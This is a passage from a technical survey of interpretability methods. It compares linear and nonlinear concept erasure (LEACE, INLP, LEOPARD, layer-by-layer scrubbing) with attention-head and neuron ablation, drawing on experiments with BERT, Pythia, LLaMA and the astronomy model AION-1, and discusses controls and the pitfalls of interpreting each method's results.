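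The INLP comparison is less damning than it looks, because the random control removed more dimensions than INLP did. For dependency labels, INLP used 779 directions, and the control used the same number of random ones. BERT's activations have only 768 entries, and 768 random directions almost certainly span the whole space, so the control deleted everything and BERT gave the same answer for every word. The same accuracy, 4.67%, appears in every experiment in the two papers that removed more than 768 random directions. INLP's directions overlapped, so removing them reduced the rank of the test activations only from 739 to 110. A fair control would have removed 629 random dimensions.

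Even with that control, INLP would be a poor choice here because it leaves so little of the activation intact and its results are unstable. For fine part of speech, Elazar and colleagues removed 585 directions, and accuracy was 56% after the random edit, well above the 12% after the targeted edit. In the repetition, INLP ran for more rounds and removed 765 directions, and the conclusion reversed. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference largely to random factors in training the classifiers.

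The choice of eraser also changes the estimated size of the effect. Erasing fine part of speech reduced accuracy by 80 points with INLP, 29 with mean projection and 23 with LEACE. Since LEACE hides the concept about as well as the others with a smaller edit, 23 is the best of these estimates. The breakdown by word class, though based on few words, suggests that the extra damage from INLP and mean projection included lower accuracy on nouns. All three methods reduced accuracy on determiners by 68 to 79 points, but on nouns INLP reduced it by 16 points, mean projection by five, and LEACE not at all.

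Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with mean projection because it takes less compute, and adding LEACE if the controls reveal problems. For a single site, the difference in compute is small, so starting with LEACE is reasonable. Their tables report one run on one model, although they found similar results in their other runs.

### Layer 6 or layer 11

The experiments so far edited only BERT's last layer. To find where the model uses part of speech, *LEACE* also reports an experiment that erases it from one layer at a time and then runs the later layers, again with all words visible. Erasing with LEACE had only mild effects before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. Erasing with INLP, which removed 360 dimensions (nearly half of the total) compared with LEACE's 17, had the largest effect at layer 6.

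Removing 360 dimensions destroys much more than part-of-speech information, and the resulting damage may not be greatest at the layer where the model uses part of speech. After an edit at layer 6, half the network still has to process the damaged activations. The random edit in this experiment removed 18 dimensions, so it is a fair control for LEACE but not for INLP.

Elazar and colleagues had run a similar experiment with INLP and subtracted the effect of removing the same number of random directions. The remaining effect was largest at layer 11, at 41 points, which is also the layer identified with LEACE. The two experiments use different sets of tags, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the erasers give different results mainly because they do different amounts of damage.

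The peak at layer 11 is harder to interpret. After erasing part of speech from one of the first seven layers, Elazar and colleagues trained probes on the layers that followed. The probes' accuracy was only 6–13 points below normal, compared with 17–46 points after erasure in the later layers. The network can recover a word's part of speech as long as the word itself is visible. Erasure at an early layer may therefore have little effect even if the next few layers use the concept, and the effect may peak at layer 11 only because too few layers remain to recover it.

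The location also depends on the input. With masked words, the effect was largest around layer 3 and at layer 12. When a word is masked, the model has to infer its part of speech from context, and it recovered poorly from early erasure. After an edit at layer 2, probes at later layers reached only 33–42%. The finding that BERT uses part of speech at layer 11 therefore applies only to reproducing visible words.

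A layer that looks special should also be compared with others at a similar depth. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, tested whether a concept direction works best at the layer just after the direction stops rotating. That layer beat the one where the classes are furthest apart in 69% of 493 combinations of model and concept. It beat control layers at matched depth in only 53%, which is indistinguishable from chance, so most of its advantage came from being later in the network.

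### Erasing at every layer

Later layers can rebuild a concept that was erased at an earlier one, so concept scrubbing erases it again at every layer. INLP is unsuitable for this because its damage accumulates across layers until the model outputs gibberish.

Each layer needs its own eraser, since concept directions change with depth. Henry measured the cosine similarity between a concept's directions at the start and end of the layer range where it forms. The average was 0.285, compared with 0.970 for repeated estimates of the same direction.

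Erasers for several layers have to be fitted in order, each on activations computed with the earlier erasers switched on, because each edit changes the activations that reach later layers. Suppose that in the intact model the class means at layer 2 differ by $(1, 0)$, so mean projection deletes the first entry. Once an eraser is active at layer 1, layer 2 might rebuild part of the concept from a nonlinear trace, so that the means now differ by $(0.3, 0.2)$. The layer 2 eraser fitted on the intact model would still delete only the first entry, leaving a difference of 0.2 in the second that a linear probe can read.

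The algorithm therefore works from the first layer to the last. With $H$ for the activations of all the training tokens and $Z$ for their labels:

1. Set $H$ to the token embeddings.
2. Fit a LEACE eraser to $H$ and $Z$, and store it.
3. Apply the eraser to $H$.
4. Run the next layer on the erased activations, and let $H$ be its output.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every layer has an eraser.

Storing $H$ between steps lets each layer run only once, but it took up to 500 GB of memory or disk space in the experiments reported in *LEACE*. Recomputing the activations from the embeddings for each new eraser avoids this storage, but the number of layer runs then grows with the square of the number of layers. A model with 32 layers needs 496 layer runs instead of 31.

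The experiments scrubbed part of speech from seven language models, applying each eraser to a layer's input just after normalisation. A tagging program labelled about 4.2 million tokens for fitting the erasers, and a separate sample of the same size served as the test set. The control removed a random subspace of the same rank at every layer, redrawn for each batch. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss from predicting tokens from their overall frequency alone.

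| Model | Intact | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

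Scrubbing LLaMA 7B with LEACE raises the loss by 1.04 bits per byte, and scrubbing it with SAL raises the loss by 2.55. Both methods remove the same linear information about part of speech from the data they are fitted to, so most of SAL's effect must come from other damage. An experiment with SAL alone would have greatly overstated how much the model depends on part of speech.

*LEACE* concludes that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. The contrast with the random edits makes some dependence very likely, but the size of the increase is harder to interpret. After scrubbing with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models do worse than a predictor that ignores context. A model that had lost only part of speech should still benefit from the topic and the preceding words, so the edit must have disrupted these models more broadly. The random control can't measure this disruption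 because it matches the edit's rank but not its size. Scrubbing with shuffled labels, also fitted layer by layer, would be a better comparison.

Scrubbing the whole network doesn't locate the concept, but a researcher can recover some information about its location by scrubbing only from layer $\ell$ onwards and varying $\ell$. If performance drops as much when scrubbing starts at layer 20 as when it starts at layer 1, then also hiding the concept from the first 19 layers causes no further drop. Each starting layer requires a new set of erasers, because the activations that reach layer 21 depend on whether layers 1 to 19 were scrubbed.

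## What linear erasure leaves behind and what else it damages

Suppose a researcher erases the number of "keys" from the residual stream after layer 12, and the model still gives "are" a higher probability than "is". The later layers may still be using the noun's number, because it could have survived in a form or place that the eraser did not reach. If the model switches to "is", that doesn't prove the later layers use number, since the edit may also have removed something else that tends to go with plural nouns.

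### Equal averages, different distributions

LEACE gives every class the same average activation, which is enough to defeat linear probes, but classes with the same average can still differ in other ways. Suppose activations have two entries, singular nouns lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and plural nouns lie evenly around a circle of radius 3 with the same centre. Both averages are $(0, 0)$, so the activations have no covariance with the label and LEACE leaves them unchanged. But $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is 1 for every singular noun and 9 for every plural one, so a probe that can square its inputs can classify every noun correctly.

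The later layers of a network are nonlinear too. Four MLP neurons that replace negative values with zero can compute

$$\max(0, x_1) + \max(0, -x_1) + \max(0, x_2) + \max(0, -x_2) = |x_1| + |x_2|.$$

This sum lies between 1 and 1.41 on the inner circle and between 3 and 4.24 on the outer one. Once the MLP sub-layer writes the sum to the residual stream, a linear probe can separate the classes perfectly.

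*LEACE* acknowledges that defeating a family of probes stops a model from using a concept only if those probes are expressive enough relative to the model. It suggests that linear erasure may still be enough in practice, because other research has found that networks encode features in linear subspaces. That is reasonable to expect of intact activations, but it doesn't tell us what remains after an edit. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a vision model. After LEACE at layer 9, a new linear probe scored only 0.59, while nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. The information remained in the covariance of the activations, as it does in the two circles, and within two layers a linear probe could read it again.

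### What nonlinear erasers cost

A stronger eraser has to make the whole distributions match. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, introduced one called LEOPARD, which projects activations onto a smaller number of dimensions. It chooses these dimensions by gradient descent, to minimise a distance between the classes called the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x, x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y, y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x, y).$$

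Here $x$ and $x'$ are projected activations from one class, and $y$ and $y'$ are from the other. The similarity function $k$ is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones. If the classes overlap completely, pairs from different classes are as similar on average as pairs from the same class, and the distance is zero. With the Gaussian similarity that LEOPARD uses, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In practice, strong linear signals are hard to remove by training, so the better version first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE.

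Saillenfest and Lemberger used nonlinear probes to test this version on BERT's 768-entry vectors for short biographies. FaRM and KRaM are earlier erasers that train a neural network to make the edit. All figures are percentages.

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1 | 54.1 |
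| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| Guessing the most common class | 53.5 | 33.5 |

LEOPARD hides gender almost completely, but even its milder setting lowers profession accuracy by 14.5 points. Erasing gender from similar vectors with LEACE lowered it by two points. Other methods sometimes offer a better trade-off than LEOPARD. On tweets labelled by dialect, LEOPARD lowered dialect accuracy from 88.0% to 57.2% and sentiment accuracy from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM lowered dialect accuracy further, to 53.7%, and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%.

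Some loss of useful information is unavoidable when the concept and the task are correlated. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) varied this correlation in synthetic data. Features independent of the erased concept remained almost perfectly recoverable, while a feature correlated with the concept degraded steadily as the correlation increased. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) examines how much information any perfect eraser could retain, and reports that existing general erasers often lose a lot. The loss also depends on the model. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that their nonlinear eraser preserved more useful information in more capable models, whose representations better separate the concept from other information.

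Saillenfest and Lemberger call nonlinear erasure largely an open problem, and it is of limited use for locating information. If a model behaves normally after an edit that leaves even nonlinear probes unable to detect number, this is stronger evidence than the same result with LEACE that the model doesn't use number at that site. But a drop in performance is weaker evidence that the model does use it, because an edit that deletes 618 of 768 dimensions also removes a lot of other information.

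### New inputs and other tokens

An eraser fitted on too few examples can leave a linear trace in new inputs. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* measured this trace by training new probes after LEACE erasure, using the split of 120, 40 and 40 examples described earlier. Across three language models and seven traits, such as humour and optimism, the probes' average accuracy was 0.893 before erasure and 0.663 after. Removing one random dimension instead left it at 0.893. LEACE removed much of the linear information about the traits, but a model running on new prompts could still have used the rest.

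A concept can also survive at tokens the edit didn't cover, and attention heads can still retrieve it from there. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers, so that a probe's direction at the last token would no longer distinguish memorised passages from paraphrases. A new probe that read the average over all tokens still distinguished them with an accuracy of 0.914 to 0.955 after layers 3 to 5. When Rupa and Andy extended the training to that average, the probe's accuracy fell to between 0.548 and 0.568, although the best nonlinear classifier still reached 0.70 to 0.79. They changed the model's weights instead of editing activations, but an activation edit at one token also misses information stored at other tokens.

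### Concepts that later layers rebuild

Even after a thorough edit, erased information may become readable again later in the network. When Zhang and colleagues erased a quantity in the astronomy model AION-1, they could read it one attention sub-layer later almost as well as without erasure ($R^2$ of 0.909, against 0.912).

Rupa and Andy found partial rebuilding in the original Pythia-70M, which has memorised texts such as the MIT software licence. They trained a probe to separate several memorised passages from paraphrases in the same style, then tested it on a passage left out of its training. To allow for differences that any two sets of texts would show, they subtracted a similar probe's accuracy at separating two sets of unmemorised paraphrases.

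Projecting the probe's direction out of the residual stream after layer 4 reduced the difference in accuracy there from 0.643 to 0.161, but part of the signal had returned by the last layer. The model still reproduced the passages. The log-probability of the memorised text fell by only 0.053 to 0.116 per token, equivalent to a 5–11% drop in the typical probability of the correct token.

Rupa and Andy conclude that the direction the probe uses is separate from whatever produces the recitation. They may be right, but some of the signal survived the edit and more of it came back, so the model never ran without it for long. The signal also partly reflects something other than memorisation, since the difference averaged 0.188 across layers in an untrained copy of the network, compared with 0.323 in the trained one.

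Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, shows how rebuilding depends on depth. Zhu fine-tuned a 28-layer language model separately on two tasks, A and B, and then added both sets of weight changes to the original model. The erased quantity was the part of the merged model's activation that the two changes don't account for separately,

$$I = h_{AB} - h_A - h_B + h_0,$$

where $h_0$ comes from the original model, $h_A$ and $h_B$ from the models with one change each, and $h_{AB}$ from the merged model. Zhu could compute this vector exactly for each prompt, so subtracting it removed it completely, without a probe or an estimated direction.

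After erasure at layer 3 or 8, the quantity had returned by the end of the network to 100% or 99% of its usual size, pointing in almost the same direction as before. After erasure at layer 14 it returned to 94%, and after layer 20 to 84%. Erasure had almost no effect on the output at layers 3 and 8, but a clear effect at layers 20 to 25. Zhu's explanation is that the rest of the activation, which the edit leaves alone, continually re-creates the missing part. This doesn't require one component to take over another's job, as happens in self-repair after an ablation. The quantity isn't a concept like grammatical number, so the percentages may not apply to concepts, but a network could re-create a concept in the same way.

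As in the BERT experiments, a late peak in the effect of erasure may show only where the network can no longer recover the concept. Suppose every layer of a 28-layer model uses grammatical number equally. If the model could not rebuild number, erasing it at the start would do the most harm, because every later layer would lose it. Suppose instead that the model normally rebuilds number within two layers but cannot do so after layer 18. Erasing number after layer 4 then affects two layers, while erasing it after layer 18 affects ten. The effect peaks at layer 18, although no layer uses number more than any other. Likewise, a null result at an early layer is evidence about only the few layers between the edit and the point where the concept returns.

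### Checking a null result

To check whether a concept survives erasure, the researcher looks for it again with the edit active, using inputs that were not used to fit the eraser. This involves training new linear and nonlinear probes at the edited site, at the other token positions and after each later layer. If a probe can still detect grammatical number at "keys", the researcher has to erase it there too. If number becomes detectable again two layers later, the researcher has to use concept scrubbing or draw a narrower conclusion.

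*What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) studies a network that sorts jets, the sprays of particles from collisions, into ten types. Under a threshold set in advance, an erasure counts as complete only if a linear probe on held-out data scores no more than 0.02 above chance, or has an $R^2$ of at most 0.02 for a continuous property. As a positive control, the paper also erases the jet type itself, which must make the network's accuracy collapse. This control is worth copying because if erasing the answer changes nothing, the experiment can't detect whether the network uses anything else.

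A probe accuracy far below chance means that the concept is still there. After Rupa and Andy's training at the last token, a new probe put every held-out passage in the wrong class, so reversing its answers would have made it perfect. They therefore report the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. Even a useless probe scores above 0.5 on average by this measure, so the baseline has to be the score of probes trained on shuffled labels.

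A successful nonlinear probe doesn't prove that the network can use what the probe found. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks until a linear probe could hardly detect one input feature (AUROC 0.508). A more flexible classifier built from decision trees still reached 0.718, but its score fell to 0.506 after they added noise equal to 10% of the activations' original typical size. Such a fragile trace makes the null result less certain but doesn't overturn it.

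### Correlated concepts

An eraser removes whatever differs on average between the labelled classes, including properties that the researcher didn't label. Suppose a model's choice of verb depends only on the nearest noun, so it wrongly continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". Let $z$ be the grammatical number of the subject and $s$ that of the nearest noun, each $+1$ for plural and $-1$ for singular. The activation is $(z, s)$, and the model's preference for "are" over "is" equals the second entry.

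Now suppose that singular and plural are equally common and the two nouns agree in 90% of the sentences used to fit the eraser. The covariance between $z$ and $s$ is then 0.8, so the difference between the class means points along $(1, 0.8)$. LEACE gives

$$(z, s) \;\to\; (0,\; s - 0.8z).$$

The preference for "are" falls by 0.8 in every sentence with a plural subject and rises by 0.8 in every sentence with a singular one. The researcher would expect exactly these changes if the model used the subject's number, but it doesn't. Restoring the true labels doesn't reveal the mistake either. If the researcher gives the model $z$ again and retrains its last step, the model can add $0.8z$ to the second entry and recover $s$ exactly.

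Erasers that project out a probe's direction can also remove part of any other feature the probe uses. Probes are trained for accuracy, so when the concept's own signal is noisy, a probe does better by also using features correlated with the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) constructed a setting as favourable as possible for learning only the concept's own features, and the trained probe still gave some weight to others. The paper treats the difficulty of isolating a concept's own features as a general limit on concept removal.

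### Shared directions

Balanced data can't separate two features if the network represents them along nearly the same direction. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors for features A and B, with cosine $\rho$ between them, an orthogonal projection that removes $v$ shortens $u$ to length $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. At $\rho = 0.9$, $u$ keeps 44% of its length.

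Another linear map can remove $v$ and leave $u$ intact, but Samanta and colleagues prove that it must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

To see why, take the vector $w = u - \rho v$, whose length is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The map sends $u$ to itself and $v$ to zero, so it sends $w$ to $u$, which has length 1. It therefore stretches $w$ by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is about 1.2 at $\rho = 0.5$, 2.3 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 7.1 at $\rho = 0.99$. Anything else along $w$, including noise, is amplified by the same factor. If the two directions are identical or exactly opposite, no linear map can remove one and keep the other.

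Samanta and colleagues measured the damage in 30 small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Each compressed 16 features into four dimensions, and the researchers placed A and B in opposite directions on one axis. Fitting LEACE to the presence of B lowered the AUROC of the network's output for B from 0.853 to 0.502, as intended, but it also more than doubled the squared error for A, from 0.020 to 0.044. LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover A, but a researcher whose behavioural measure depended on A would have seen that measure worsen and concluded that the network was using B.

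Exact opposition is an extreme case, but when Samanta and colleagues let the networks learn their own directions, A and B still ended up nearly opposite in 5% of runs. This rose to 48% when they changed the data to make the two features less likely to occur together.

### A direction wrongly blamed for an error

Overlap may also explain why an edit can have the opposite of the expected effect. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied Pythia 160M at an early stage of training, when it usually gets the indirect-object task wrong, choosing the correct name over the repeated one only 31.7% of the time. At the second mention of the repeated name, a linear direction distinguishes repeated names from new ones. If this direction caused the error, removing it should reduce the error.

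Removing the direction made the error worse. When Dahiya and Blondin removed half, one, two and four times the direction, accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.7%, 29.0%, 27.0% and 23.0%. The first changes are small, since the fall to 29.0% is only eight answers out of 300, but accuracy kept falling at every step. Removing a direction fitted to shuffled labels, an orthogonal direction or a random one left accuracy roughly unchanged, so the harm depended on this particular direction. It either helped the model or overlapped with something that did.

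An ablation suggested a different cause. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the logit difference between the correct and repeated names rose by 0.804. A mistaken suspicion like this is much easier to notice when researchers predict the sign of an effect before the experiment.

### Checking a positive result

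To check whether an edit also removed properties correlated with the concept, the researcher lists candidates and trains a probe for each one on intact activations. The researcher then applies these probes to the edited activations without retraining them, because the model's later layers are not retrained either. In the example with two nouns, the probe for $s$ would be wrong by 0.8 on every sentence. A retrained classifier would not reveal this error, because $s - 0.8z$ always has the same sign as $s$.

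If a probe finds such damage, the next step is to refit the eraser on examples in which the two properties vary independently. When the nouns disagree in half the sentences, the difference between the class means points along $(1, 0)$, and LEACE no longer changes $s$. The effect on the verb disappears, which shows that it came from the nearest noun. If the damage persists with balanced data, the two directions probably overlap in the network, and the experiment can't show that either property alone caused the effect.

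Random controls can't replace these checks, because they test only for general damage. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* runs a demanding version of that test, comparing each loss of accuracy with the losses from 999 matched null erasers. The paper also treats losses from erasing a property at an intermediate layer as lower bounds on how much the network relies on it, since nonlinear traces may survive. That interpretation is safe only if the eraser removed nothing else the network uses, because removing correlated information can make the measured loss larger than the true reliance.

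## Choosing between component removal and concept erasure

Ablation and erasure can give different results for the same network, and the difference is often more informative than either result alone. For example, in a November 2026 study of AION-1, Zhang and colleagues applied both methods to the task of predicting a galaxy's redshift, the fractional shift of its light toward longer wavelengths. AION-1 predicts redshift with an $R^2$ of 0.869 from nine numbers describing the galaxy's brightness and the foreground dust, and 0.931 when it also receives an image.

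The researchers left the model's 12 layers unchanged and trained a small network, the readout, to estimate redshift from the layers' output. Most of the benefit of the image came from the first layer, so they examined that layer's 12 attention heads, numbered 1 to 12.

### Information spread over many heads

Head 1 gave the best probe results for seven of eight properties, including a galaxy's spatial extent ($R^2$ = 0.767). Its output varied mainly with distance from the centre of the image, as one would expect from a head that measures size. But zeroing its output changed the redshift $R^2$ by less than 0.002, even among the most extended galaxies. The researchers also replaced each galaxy's Head 1 output with that of another galaxy with the same redshift but a very different extent. On average, this moved the prediction by less than 1% of the gap between the two galaxies' predictions.

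Ablating Head 1 left much of the information about extent in the layer, since a probe on the other eleven heads still reached an $R^2$ of 0.771, compared with 0.891 for all twelve. Zhang and colleagues therefore used LEACE to erase extent from the layer's whole output. This reduced the $R^2$ of a new probe from 0.903 to 0, but it returned to 0.909 after the next attention sub-layer. Even so, the erasure lowered the $R^2$ of a redshift probe at the end of the network by 0.054, compared with 0.011 when they fitted the eraser to shuffled labels.

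A researcher who used only ablation would have correctly concluded that the model can do without Head 1, but might then have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use extent. Erasure alone would have given evidence that extent matters, but wouldn't have shown whether one head or twelve supplied it.

The erasure result doesn't firmly establish that later layers use extent. The redshift probe lost 0.105 at the edited site, before any later layer had run, so the direction for extent also carried information about redshift. Some of the final loss may come from this overlap, and shuffled labels don't control for that. The loss is also in a probe's accuracy, whereas the researchers scored the head ablations with the readout.

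Altered images give better evidence that the model uses extent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced every image with a small blob of the same brightness, the redshift $R^2$ fell to 0.309 for the most extended fifth of galaxies, but only to 0.671 for the most compact fifth. Blurring the images instead reduced accuracy more for compact galaxies, with an $R^2$ of 0.540 for the most compact and 0.793 for the most extended. If accuracy had fallen only because the altered images were unusual, the drop would not have depended on the galaxy's true size in this way.

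### A head that matters for an unknown reason

Head 3 is the reverse case. A probe could recover little about a galaxy's dust from its output ($R^2$ of 0.264, compared with 0.589 at the end of the network), and it ranked last of the twelve heads in its layer for spatial extent. Yet zeroing it lowered the redshift $R^2$ by 0.052, while zeroing any other head in the layer lowered it by at most 0.003. For the dustiest fifth of galaxies, zeroing Head 3 lowered $R^2$ by 0.108 to 0.754, slightly below the 0.774 that the model reaches for these galaxies without an image. When the researchers kept Head 3 and replaced the outputs of the other eleven heads with their averages, the overall $R^2$ was still 0.928.

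Zhang and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, that Head 3 corrects for dust, by erasing dust from the head's output. The readout did no worse on the dustiest galaxies than with a shuffled-label eraser. They then erased a different quantity, the amount by which the image changes the prediction for each galaxy. This lowered performance by 0.019 more than its control did, so the test could detect information that the readout uses. But that was less than a fifth of the drop from zeroing the head, and no one knows what accounts for the rest. They tested several operations that astronomers would expect, such as correcting for dust in the Milky Way or mapping colour across the image, and none explained the head's effect.

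With ablation alone, a researcher would have found the right head and probably given it the wrong job, because its effect is largest for dusty galaxies. With only the dust eraser, the researcher would have had no reason to think that Head 3 mattered at all. (The eraser acted on this head's output, so the result doesn't show that AION-1 ignores dust elsewhere.)

Language models show a similar split between attention heads that represent a concept consistently and heads that affect the answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranked heads by how much patching them changed the answer, and separately by how consistently they represented a concept. The two kinds of head were in similar layers, but the top 20 in each ranking had almost no heads in common.

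### What each method offers

| | Component removal | Concept erasure |
|---|---|---|
| What the edit removes | everything one component writes about the input | one labelled property, whichever components wrote it |
| Labels needed | none for the edit, only a score for the behaviour | a label for every example used to fit the eraser |
| Specificity | picks out a component, not a property | picks out a property and its correlates, not a component |
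| Distance from normal activations | depends on the replacement value | small on average with LEACE, but sometimes large at single tokens |
| Exposure to compensation | other components may carry the same information or adjust | later layers may rebuild the property |
| Cost | one run of the test set per component | one fit per property and site, plus new probes and control erasers |
| What a drop supports | the behaviour needs something this component writes | the behaviour needs something the eraser removed at this site, ideally the property |

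The AION-1 study shows why researchers need to check in each experiment how far an ablation moves activations from their normal values. Replacing Head 3's output with its average reduced performance by 0.099, almost twice the 0.052 reduction from zeroing it, although using the average usually does less damage. Optimal ablation could select zero as its constant, so removing the part of the output that varies between galaxies need not reduce performance by more than 0.052. The rest of the 0.099 must come from the average's effect on later computation.

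A researcher who applies an eraser to individual tokens should normally fit it to individual tokens too. An eraser fitted to Head 3's average output over the 585 tokens of a galaxy with an image badly distorted the individual tokens. Even when fitted with shuffled labels, it did more harm than zeroing the whole head. Zhang and colleagues solved this by fitting the dust eraser to individual tokens.

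It is hard to make an ablation more specific, even with good controls. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) zeroed each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads on a copying task. The model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. Zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for other heads from the same layers.

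The five heads clearly matter for copying, but they may matter just as much for other tasks. Their average effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.139, and about 8% of random sets of five heads had a difference at least as large. When Huang repeated the test with 500 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets had one at least as large.

Computing time is rarely the reason to prefer one method. Huang's experiment, including 1,000 random sets for each control, took 199 seconds on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. The random sets needed no extra runs of the model because Huang averaged effects already measured for single heads. Obtaining labels often takes more work than the computation. Templates can label the number of "keys" automatically, but the dust values for AION-1 came from fitting models of stars and dust to each galaxy's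 light.

### Four combinations of results

Running both methods gives one of four combinations, where "large" means clearly larger than the effect of the matching control:

| Ablating the component | Erasing the concept | Readings that remain open |
|---|---|---|
| large effect | large effect | the component supplies the concept, or each edit removes something different that the behaviour needs |
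| large effect | small effect | the component matters for another reason, or the concept survived the erasure |
| small effect | large effect | several components carry the concept, others compensate, or the eraser removed a correlated property |
| small effect | small effect | the behaviour needs neither, or it has another route around each edit |

The relative sizes of the ablation and erasure effects can depend on where the researcher erases the concept. For Head 1 and spatial extent, both effects are small if the researcher edits only that head's output, as the swap between galaxies showed. If the researcher erases spatial extent from the whole layer, ablation has a small effect and erasure has a larger one. Both results are correct, because the first erasure tests only the head's output and the second tests the whole layer. Researchers can compare the sizes of the ablation and erasure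 effects only if they use the same measure and the same inputs for both.

When ablating a component and erasing a concept both have large effects, the most useful follow-up is to erase the concept from that component's output alone. Suppose ablating one head lowers the logit difference between "are" and "is" by 2, and erasing grammatical number from the whole residual stream lowers it by 3. If erasing number from only the head's output lowers the difference by 1.9, number accounts for nearly all of the head's effect. If it lowers the difference by only 0.2, the head mostly contributes something else, and most of the information about number that determines the verb comes from other components.

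Ablating Head 3 had a large effect, but erasing dust had a small one. The same pattern appeared in the networks trained on brackets, where the attention link that mattered presumably carries the type of the open bracket, not its depth. The next step in such cases is to erase other candidate properties from the component's output. This requires the researcher to think of the right property and have labels for it, and the work on Head 3 stopped at that point.

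If ablation has a small effect and erasure a large one, the researcher should remove components in groups. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) did this with four heads in the first layer of a trained transformer. Removing the heads one at a time reduced accuracy on the test task from 0.843 to 0.831, 0.807, 0.772 and 0.596, while removing all four reduced it to 0.151. The four separate losses add up to 0.366, little more than half the joint loss of 0.692. Removing four other heads from the same layer had almost no effect, so the number of heads removed does not by itself explain the loss. If removing even large groups has little effect, the eraser may have removed a correlated property.

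The weakest result is when component removal and concept erasure both have small effects, because redundancy and self-repair can mask the effect of removing a component, and later layers can rebuild an erased concept. Small effects are informative only if the same edits have a clear effect in a case where the researcher already knows they should.

It also helps to measure both readability and behaviour after every edit. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) proposes tracing which internal features contribute to a concept probe's score and which contribute to the next token, then removing those that appear on only one of the two lists. If the concept and the output have separate pathways, removing the probe-only features should lower the probe's score without changing the token, and removing the token-only features should do the reverse. Leaving out head 1 of AION-1 matches the first half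 of this pattern, lowering the readability of extent from 0.891 to 0.771 while hardly changing the predicted redshift.

### Choosing the unit

Units of several sizes lie between a whole layer and a single direction. Joshi and colleagues note that researchers treat neurons, directions, learned dictionary entries or parts of circuits as the basic unit, and that each choice rests on a different assumption about what makes a unit interpretable. If the unit is poorly chosen, information that is spread across several units can look absent.

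Heads are a natural unit for studying how information moves between tokens, and a single attention link is a finer one. Sharma and colleagues trained networks with one head per layer on template sentences in which up to three other nouns separated the subject from the verb. Blocking the link from the verb to the subject reduced agreement to chance in three of four training runs. Ablating the whole head would also have removed everything it moved between other positions. In the sentence about the keys, blocking the link from the last token before the verb to "keys" would test one route by which information about the plural might move.

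A neuron is a component whose output lies along a single direction. With activation $a$ and output weights $w$, it adds the vector $a\,w$ to the residual stream, so ablating it removes only that vector from its layer's output. If each neuron responded to one concept, ablating it would be almost as specific as erasing that concept, and would need no labels. The usual objection is that neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is why many researchers prefer sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express activations as combinations of learned directions.

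New evidence weakened this objection in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many responses that seem unrelated developed from one another. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and the 90% as a rough figure, since it depends on the minimum activation counted and on what counts as one job.

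For ablation, what a neuron adds to the output matters more than what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work done at Anthropic, reports that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the token "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Ablating this neuron would remove its contribution to "John", so a wrong answer about the Gospel would not show that the neuron stores a fact about the Bible.

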